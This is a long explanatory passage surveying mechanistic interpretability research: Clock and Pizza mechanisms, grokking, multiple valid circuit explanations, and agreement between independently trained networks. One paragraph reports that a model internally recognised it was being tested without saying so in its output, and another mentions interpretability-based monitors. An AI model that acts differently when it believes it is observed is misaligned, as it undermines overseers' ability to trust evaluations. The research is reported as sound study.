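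Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method the Clock and describe it in three steps:

1. Place each number on a circle. The number a goes to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers are.
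2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

One circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. With p = 59 and frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.994. Adding the scores from a second circle with k = 17 gives 2 for the correct answer and 0.76 for the next number. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies.

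Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can use another method, which they call the Pizza. It also places the numbers on circles, but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line, or which thin pair of pizza slices around it, contains the average. The score is

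|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it is zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average alone doesn't distinguish these pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network overcomes this by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

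Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different positions, and another with fixed, uniform attention. In the second network, the correct answer's score depended strongly on a − b, as expected from the Pizza method. When they kept only one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in that network's scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula. That network's accuracy was 32.8 percent with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 percent with three circles, and its score for the correct answer did not depend strongly on a − b.

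The architecture makes each method easier or harder to learn. The Clock has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza only needs absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute one. The learned method could switch sharply when Zhong and colleagues changed the network's width or the strength of its attention. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

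McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem finds a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. One group leaves many possible answers, but combining groups from several circles identifies the right one. This works even when p is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

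They also proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log n, where n is the modulus, is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. Their trained networks used about that many frequencies for moduli of very different sizes. This was true of transformers and of other networks with trainable inputs or more than one hidden layer.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The shared scheme explains why both need several circles, but it leaves out the step that makes the Pizza weak on opposite numbers. Predicting a network's errors after removing a circle therefore still requires knowing which version it used. Either way, a person can state the steps and test them. In modular addition, good prediction comes with readable structure, though more than one mechanism can provide it.

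### A perfect fit that changes during training

A network that learns modular arithmetic can go from memorization to a general method in a single training run. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that small transformers can fit all their training problems but fail on new ones for a long time, then suddenly start getting the new ones right. They called this grokking.

Sheppard and colleagues show such a run for division modulo 97. Here x/y is the whole number from 0 to 96 whose product with y leaves a remainder of x when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and got at least 99 percent of that half right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands more steps. That accuracy reached 99 percent only after about 79,000 steps.

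There are 4,656 held-out problems with 97 possible answers each, so a network that fits the training half could answer the rest in 97^4,656 ways, or about 10^9,250, only one of which is entirely correct. By step 1,000 the network already fitted nearly all the training labels, and those labels didn't change between then and step 79,000, so something other than accuracy on them moved it to a better solution.

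Training can continue after the network predicts every training label correctly because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. Weight decay also keeps pushing the network towards smaller weights. In experiments by Sheppard and colleagues, half of the runs with weight decay had grokked by 98,000 steps, while it took 1,255,000 steps for half of the runs without it to grok. All eight runs in each group eventually grokked, so weight decay sped up grokking but wasn't essential.

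The mechanism develops gradually, even though the jump in accuracy looks sudden. Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network first memorizes the training problems, then builds the rotation-based method alongside the memorized answers, and finally loses the memorized part, which is when accuracy on new problems jumps. Sheppard and colleagues also saw blurred versions of the final regular patterns well before their network grokked. A network can therefore contain part of a general method for a while and still fail on almost every new problem.

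Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether encouraging regular internal activity would make networks predict well sooner. With the second, compressing network attached to the attention weights, the median run grokked after 8,000 steps instead of 98,000. This suggests that regularity helps, but the second network may not have had to learn which patterns are regular. In some versions, one with fixed random weights also helped, cutting the median to 33,000 or 41,000 steps.

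The two skull networks compute nearly the same function by different mechanisms, but when a network groks, both its mechanism and its function change. Grokking therefore shows that structure and good prediction can develop together, but it doesn't show that good prediction requires that particular structure.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a known physical law in a network that predicts well. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where planets in simulated solar systems would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

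Newton's law produces these orbits. It gives the force between two bodies as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this law should be able to use it for a related task after a little more training. They trained the network further to output the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the forces it predicted. The formulas didn't resemble Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

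They conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb specific to its task. But their method tests how the network adapts to a new task and doesn't trace how it predicts orbits. A network could compute something like a force in a form that a little extra training can't easily turn into an output.

A network can predict a planet's orbit without calculating the force on the planet. A single planet moves around its sun in an ellipse, as Kepler described before Newton explained why. A network could fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along it. This method would be compact and readable, but someone searching the network for Newton's law would miss it.

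If a planet is much lighter than its sun, its acceleration is GM/r², where M is the sun's mass and r is the distance between them, so the planet's own mass doesn't affect its path. A planet ten times as heavy would follow the same path under ten times the force. A network given only the path could therefore compute the acceleration exactly but have no way to determine the force. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction need not produce the law a physicist would expect, but weaker evidence that the network had no readable structure.

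Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on sequences of legal moves developed an internal record of the board, but researchers later found that it updated this record with many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two specific neighbouring squares were occupied. A person can read and test such a rule, but the network had a long list of them, while the game has a few general rules.

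### Whether good prediction requires readable structure

Two networks that compute the same function get the same score on any test of their outputs, however different their mechanisms are. In the skull example, two networks compute at least very nearly the same function, but people can read the mechanism of one, while researchers have found little order in the other. A network that predicts well therefore sometimes has readable structure, but good prediction does not guarantee it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) makes a related point about causal models, where different internal mechanisms can agree even on the effects of intervening on the observable variables.

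The construction of Zhang and colleagues, with 2n + d weights, can store the answers to all 9,312 modular division problems in 18,626 weights. That network would give the same answers as one that had grokked the task perfectly, but it would look up each answer by the problem's position on a line, without doing any modular arithmetic. A person could describe the lookup but would learn nothing about division from it.

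One argument that good prediction does require structure is that nobody could learn this table from half of the problems, because that half doesn't contain the other answers and guessing them all would succeed about once in 10^9,250 attempts. A network that learns from one half and gets the other half right must be using something the two halves share. For a large enough task, even storing the answers is impossible. There are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any network could store, so a network that added nearly all of them correctly would have to reuse the same steps for many pairs.

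The skull experiment is not evidence against this reply. The trained network was fitted to every pixel, so it never had to infer one side of the skull from the other, and using the symmetry would not have improved its fit. The experiment shows that a network's outputs do not determine its mechanism, but it leaves open whether a network can learn from part of a symmetric pattern, predict the rest correctly and still have no internal trace of the symmetry.

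The reply establishes less about the mechanism than it might seem to. In modular addition, a network that represented 3 and 5 identically would give the same answer to 3 + b and 5 + b, and at least one of those answers would be wrong. A network that solves the task perfectly must therefore represent every number differently, but it doesn't have to arrange them in a circle, and Zhong and colleagues found networks that don't. McCracken and colleagues could answer that many of the differences between networks disappear in a more abstract description, but the more abstract the required structure is, the less it reveals about what a particular network does.

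The reply is also weaker for tasks without a short exact rule. No one has a formula for recognizing frogs, and a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time could rely on thousands of partial clues. Even where a short rule exists, a network could carry it out in steps that no person can follow.

Kumar and colleagues suggest an experiment that bears on the reply. It would train one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and eventually a vast number. At some point the network might begin to represent symmetry once and reuse it, or it might just add more disconnected pieces. They left this for future work. A small result from Do and colleagues points toward the second outcome. When they trained one network on three images and pruned it in the same way as before, it lacked the readable neurons that the method had produced for single images. But those images required different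 network depths, and a shared rule would help much less with three separate pictures than with a large collection of skulls.

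## Several valid explanations of one trained network

The two skull networks call for different explanations because their weights differ. Researchers can also arrive at conflicting explanations of a single network whose weights they know exactly. This problem is separate from the fact that training data doesn't determine a unique set of weights. An explanation is a shorter description of the network's calculations, and many different descriptions can pass the tests researchers use to accept one.

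Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks small enough that a computer could search the possible explanations and count how many passed the field's tests.

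### Circuit first or algorithm first

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. Méloux and colleagues divide the methods for finding such explanations into two strategies, based on whether researchers identify the algorithm or its location first.

In "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit and then interpret its neurons. The success of pruning and winning tickets is one reason to expect small circuits to exist. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit, run alone, gives a different answer from the full network. To interpret a circuit, researchers assign each neuron a step of an algorithm and a rule for reading its activity, such as "above 0.5 means true". The interpretation is consistent if the values read from each neuron always follow from the values read from the neurons that feed it.

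In the "what-then-where" approach, researchers propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They test a proposed location with an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another. For example, XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm for it computes P = A OR B and Q = A AND B, and outputs 1 when P is 1 and Q is 0. For the inputs (1, 1), P and Q are both 1, so the algorithm outputs 0. If we replace that Q with the Q from the run on (1, 0), which is 0, the algorithm outputs 1.

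To check whether a neuron holds Q, researchers make the same swap in the network. They record the neuron's activity on (1, 0), run the network on (1, 1), and overwrite the neuron's activity with the recorded value. If the neuron holds Q, the network should now output 1, as the algorithm does. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. XOR has four inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs, and a perfect score requires agreement on all 16.

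### Forty-five thousand readings of one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR without error. Reading each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted, with a combined 159 placements that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

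Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. The interpretations differ because a logic gate has only two values, so the reader has to choose a cutoff between low and high activity. For example, one neuron in the first hidden layer has low activity when both inputs are on, medium activity when one is on and high activity when neither is. A cutoff below the medium level makes the neuron a NAND gate ("not both"), and a cutoff above it makes the neuron a NOR gate ("neither").

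Some combinations of first-layer outputs never occur, which creates more ambiguity. Suppose the first layer holds one NAND gate and one NOR gate. NAND is off only when both inputs are on, and NOR is then off too, so the next layer never receives NAND off with NOR on. A neuron that copies NAND and a neuron that computes "NAND or NOR" differ only on that combination, so they give the same output for every input to the network.

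The 24 readings differ even on which neuron computes XOR. In one, a second-layer neuron detects whether the inputs match, and the output neuron computes XOR by negating the result. In another, a different second-layer neuron computes XOR, and the output neuron copies it.

Part of this variety comes from describing neurons only as logic gates. The neuron with three levels of activity tracks how many inputs are on, and both gate readings follow from that description. Allowing other kinds of description would therefore merge some of the 24 readings, but not the 85 circuits, which differ in the neurons and connections they keep.

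### Wider networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

Wider networks had more valid explanations when Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. The numbers might have fallen if a small part of each larger network had performed the whole computation and the rest had stayed inactive. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation, and they undercount circuit interpretations because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

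Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once from the same two inputs. They expected networks that computed more gates to use their neurons more economically, and the number of explanations did fall as they added gates, up to four. Beyond four, it didn't change significantly. Greater size therefore increased the number of explanations while more tasks reduced it, and these experiments don't show which effect matters more in a large network that performs many tasks.

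Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in MNIST. They could not search all of it, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each and led to a single output, using the signals that the earlier layers produced for real images. They found 3,209 valid circuits in these last layers. Attaching any of them to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the full network has at least 3,209. But these circuits differ only in which of the last 21 connections they keep, out of about 117,000. The result shows that the ambiguity also occurs in a network trained on images, but not that such a network has thousands of circuits small enough to be useful explanations.

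### What stricter tests can rule out

Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Choosing the simplest explanation can fail. Suppose two hidden neurons both copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. Each neuron alone is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, so there are two perfect circuits of the same size. But switching off the first neuron while the input is on leaves the output on, so the first neuron alone can't be the mechanism. The same test on the second neuron shows that it can't be the whole mechanism either. Only the explanation that includes both neurons predicts every result.

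*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this situation overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the same effect, and recommends more targeted interventions to address it. The paper distinguishes this from underspecification, in which many explanations match the same observations. For underspecification, it recommends restricting the kinds of explanation that researchers will accept.

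Méloux and colleagues look for stricter criteria in causal abstraction, the mathematical theory behind interchange interventions. Under the full theory, an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states, whereas researchers currently check only the neurons the explanation mentions. They would also have to show that any component they leave out has no relevant effect. In the example with two copies, a circuit that omitted the second neuron would fail this requirement.

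### Mappings that can fit almost any algorithm

Causal abstraction also has a weakness. Researchers rarely assume that each intermediate value sits in its own neuron, so they usually apply a transformation to a layer's activity, swap part of the result between two runs, and then reverse the transformation. They train the transformation to maximize interchange intervention accuracy. In most studies the transformation is linear, so it can only mix neurons in fixed proportions.

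Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, if the transformation can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. The test then can't distinguish between those algorithms. The main assumptions are that each layer's activity preserves all the information about the input, that every layer can be set to produce any output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

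Roughly, because the activity identifies the input, the transformation can itself compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, then set the activity so that the network outputs that answer. A perfect score would then reflect the power of the transformation and provide no evidence about how the network computes its answers.

Sutter and colleagues also found this effect in practice, using a task called indirect object identification. For example, after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". They tested a simple algorithm that picks the answer based on the order of the names. With non-linear transformations, this algorithm aligned perfectly with language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. A model with 410 million weights began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps,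 but the most complex transformation aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start. With linear transformations, alignment improved roughly in step with the model's ability.

Restricting the transformation to linear functions therefore makes the test informative again. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the transformation may be.

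The alignment failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the transformation's training data. Failure on new inputs is also how experimenters detect a memorizing network, which suggests that an explanation should have to work on inputs that were not used to find it.

### Many circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether the circuits they find are interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to predict D. The researchers used the same task and search method throughout and varied only how common the copied words or word fragments were.

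The search produced 75 circuits with different connections, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, so the differences don't show that the models process rare and common words differently. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. Repeating the search with the same group of words also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundant routes through the model. The search removes connections one at a time, and tiny differences determine which of several equivalent routes remains.

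They also ran the analysis on small transformers they had trained to use two different rules, and it detected the difference. So the method can find separate mechanisms where they exist, at least in that case.

But circuits aren't always interchangeable. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, taking every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections. About 48 percent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44 percent in the late ones. The circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict, so they were not different descriptions of one mechanism. Among circuits of the same size, the conclusions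 were still more consistent than for randomly chosen circuits, which means the searches had found something real about the model.

The two studies are compatible if the choice of test explains much of the disagreement. Makou and colleagues always searched in the same way, while Mahale varied several choices, including the measure of success. One of Mahale's measures scores a circuit by how well it works alone, and another by how much damage its removal does. In the network with two copies of the input, one neuron passes the first measure, but only the pair passes the second. Mahale's results partly support this reading. Pairs of analyses led to different summary statements 73 percent of the time. Fixing the measure of success reduced this more than fixing any other choice did, but only to 59 percent.

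In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons, using two-step questions such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity when the model was asked only the first step, which country the tower is in. In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one, such as "France" above "Paris".

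Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change, so a claim that "these neurons" cause an answer can be true of two separate groups at once. Such pairs occurred more often when the model was less confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that an explanation can pass a common test and still be wrong. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons did not store the answer, however, since replacing their activity with their activity on questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model relied on these neurons, but they were active at nearly the same level for every question,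 so their activity did not indicate which city was correct.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing between explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes altered copies of two models to test whether they share an interpretation. The changes affect only components that don't matter for the task, so each copy should keep its original's interpretation. If the second model's internal activity resembles the first model's as closely as the altered copies' activity does, the method counts the two models as equivalent.

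In the paper, Sun and Toneva tested the method on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and built 100 networks for each algorithm. Equivalence scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the method also detected the broader similarity between related algorithms.

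This only partly solves the problem of multiple circuits. Making the copies requires deciding which components don't matter, and for language models Sun and Toneva relied on circuits from earlier studies. A different circuit could lead to different copies. We can also find that two models are equivalent without knowing what either one is doing.

### Explanations that only have to be useful

Another response is to stop requiring a single explanation. On the pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and change a network's behaviour. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

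The comparison holds only while the competing explanations agree on everything people want to use them for. The explanation "the first neuron copies the input" correctly predicts the two-copy network's output on every normal input, but it fails when someone switches that neuron off. Anyone who plans to edit a network therefore needs an explanation that has passed tests on similar edits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic position and asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer and report how uncertain its answers are.

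*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes explanations that can be useful without being complete. One language model turns a pattern of internal activity into text, and another is trained to rebuild the activity from that text. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used these texts to find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

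In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was prioritising this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly tried to understand networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigators need to know why models have misbehaved. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Monitors based on such tools already run in Anthropic's products, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

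Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). These decisions show that two leading teams no longer expect complete explanations soon enough to make them their main goal. Lindsey's reasons are urgency and difficulty, so the change is not evidence that a complete explanation is impossible or that there would be more than one.

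Many researchers describe a network through features, which are patterns that a second model learns to extract from its activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that there are other ways to divide up the same activity. Some practitioners are more optimistic about detailed explanations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for studying the neurons themselves. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image classifier were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that networks in general are already made of readable parts.

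Starting from neurons would remove the ambiguity in choosing features, because the network's architecture determines its neurons, but it would still leave open which neurons explain a given answer. Yavuz also worked with individual neurons, and often found two separate groups that could each change the answer.

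## How far independently trained networks agree

Infinitely many weight settings can fit the same data, but training may reach only a few kinds. If separately trained networks always arrived at the same function by the same mechanism, the solutions that training never reaches would hardly matter, and an explanation of one network would hold for the others. To find out, researchers train several networks separately and compare their predictions and internal activity.

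### Two training runs on the same data

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same images and measured how often the two disagreed on new ones. In one experiment, ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images differed only in their initialization. On average, a network misclassified 33.7 percent of the test images, and a pair disagreed on 30.7 percent. Networks that started from the same weights but saw the images in a different order had similar rates of 33.5 and 30.2 percent.

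These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so training had reached clearly different functions. They could still have disagreed much more, because two networks with this error rate would disagree on 67.4 percent of the images if they were never wrong about the same one. The actual figures imply that both were wrong on at least 18 percent of the images, compared with about 11 percent if their mistakes were independent, so some images were hard for both networks.

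Jiang and colleagues were more interested in how close the disagreement rate was to the error rate, because anyone can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. They traced the match to calibration. In a calibrated group of networks, a label that 80 percent of the networks give is correct 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose 80 percent of the networks label each of 100 images "frog" and the rest label it "ship". If the group is calibrated, 80 of the images show frogs and 20 show ships. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 percent. On average, a single network mislabels 16 of the 80 frogs and 16 of the 20 ships, so its error rate is also 32 percent. The two rates match at every other level of agreement too, so they match overall.

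This theorem concerns averages over many training runs and doesn't explain why the disagreement between a single pair of networks is so close to their test error. It also requires calibration on the new data, which Jiang and colleagues observed but did not derive. Checking calibration requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They trained networks on one style of image (photos, artworks, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on another. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement approximately matched test error except when they were trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photos. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration gets worse as networks disagree more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful.

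Good prediction guarantees some agreement between networks. Two networks that each err on 1 percent of the test images can disagree on at most 2 percent of them, regardless of how they work internally. But this limit applies only to inputs like those in the test set.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Average test accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard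 deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16.0 percent of the ordinary test images, well below their error rate of 24.1 percent, so the match that Jiang and colleagues found did not hold here. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, pairs disagreed on 50.9 percent. Networks that give different outputs for the same image must also differ in mechanism, at least in detail, because a network's mechanism determines its outputs.

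Underspecification can also affect models with a clear mechanism and meaningful parts. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so we can't use early case counts to tell apart settings that give the same difference. The settings β = 0.5, D = 5 and β = 0.4, D = 10 both give 0.3, but the first predicts that 23 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 40 percent.

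### The Rashomon effect and simple models

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described this abundance of good models and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, treats it as helpful for interpretability, because if many models are about equally accurate, a simple one is probably among them.

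*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose training loss is below a chosen threshold. The argument that this set contains simple models assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that if we pack the set with as many separate balls of radius δ as will fit, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

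For example, suppose each model is a single slope, and call a slope simple if it has one decimal place. Every slope is then within 0.05 of a simple one. If all slopes from 1.32 to 1.68 fit the data well enough, that range has room for three non-overlapping balls of radius 0.05, and it contains the simple slopes 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. If only slopes from 1.42 to 1.47 fit the data, the range has no room for a ball and contains no simple slope.

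Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world causes large Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that predict about equally well. When outcomes are partly random, no model can predict them very well, and many models score close to the best possible. A rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* is to compare the scores of very different methods, such as decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks. Similar scores suggest that the Rashomon set is large and therefore contains a simple model that does as well.

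The argument depends heavily on the assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones. This is plausible for predicting an outcome from a short table of facts about a person, but less so for recognizing a frog from 3,072 pixel values. The rule of thumb also gives little reason to expect a simple model for images, since test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues ranged from about 51 to 86 percent depending on the architecture. Even where a simple model exists, it may be hard to find by optimization, as *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) acknowledges, so training can still return a complicated one.

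### Comparing what layers contain

A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input. Permutation matching can line up two networks' representations when their neurons are in a different order, but not when the networks mix the same information across several neurons in different ways.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) deals with both. It looks for a weighted sum of one layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that rise and fall together as closely as possible over a set of inputs. It then looks for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, combined the resulting correlations ρᵢ into a distance,

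d = 1 − (α₁ρ₁ + … + α_cρ_c)

The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for sums that account for more of the first layer's activity. The distance is 0 when one layer is a reversible linear mixture of the other.

In one experiment, researchers trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five on one fixed set of random labels, which the networks could only memorize. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, perhaps because any image classifier needs to detect edges. In later layers, the networks trained on the true labels were much more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. Two memorizing networks differed as much from each other as either did from a network trained on the true labels, even though both had learned the same random labels. This fits Attri and Guth's finding that memorizing networks disagree on new images.

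Learning a real pattern therefore narrows the range of representations that training reaches, but not to a single one, since the later layers of the networks trained on true labels still differed considerably. Wider networks learned more similar representations, and networks with more similar representations predicted better, with a correlation of −0.96 between distance and test accuracy. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio suggest that wide networks may be more likely to contain the same winning ticket, but they also note that theory predicts the same trend for very wide networks without reference to tickets.

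The clearest sign that training reaches only a few kinds of solution comes from a comparison of 200 networks with the same architecture and various learning rates. Their representations fell into five groups, almost the same ones that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had found by an unrelated method, switching off neurons. A different set of networks or learning rates could give a different number of groups.

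### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that capable networks are converging on one representation, even when some learn from images and others from text. They expect this representation to be a statistical model of the world behind both the images and the text, so they named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

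The measure uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image, it compares the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly with the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to that image's caption. The score is the average fraction of images in the first list whose captions are in the second. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models, but the highest similarity score was only 0.16, meaning that on average they shared fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

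They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealized case, where a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur together. The similarity it assigns to observations a and b then equals, up to a constant,

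log( P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) )

This compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If every image had exactly one caption and every caption exactly one image, these probabilities would be the same for images and captions, so the two networks would learn the same similarities. But real captions leave out most of what an image shows. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, for another family of training methods, the solutions for two kinds of data are the same up to a rotation if both kinds depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it.

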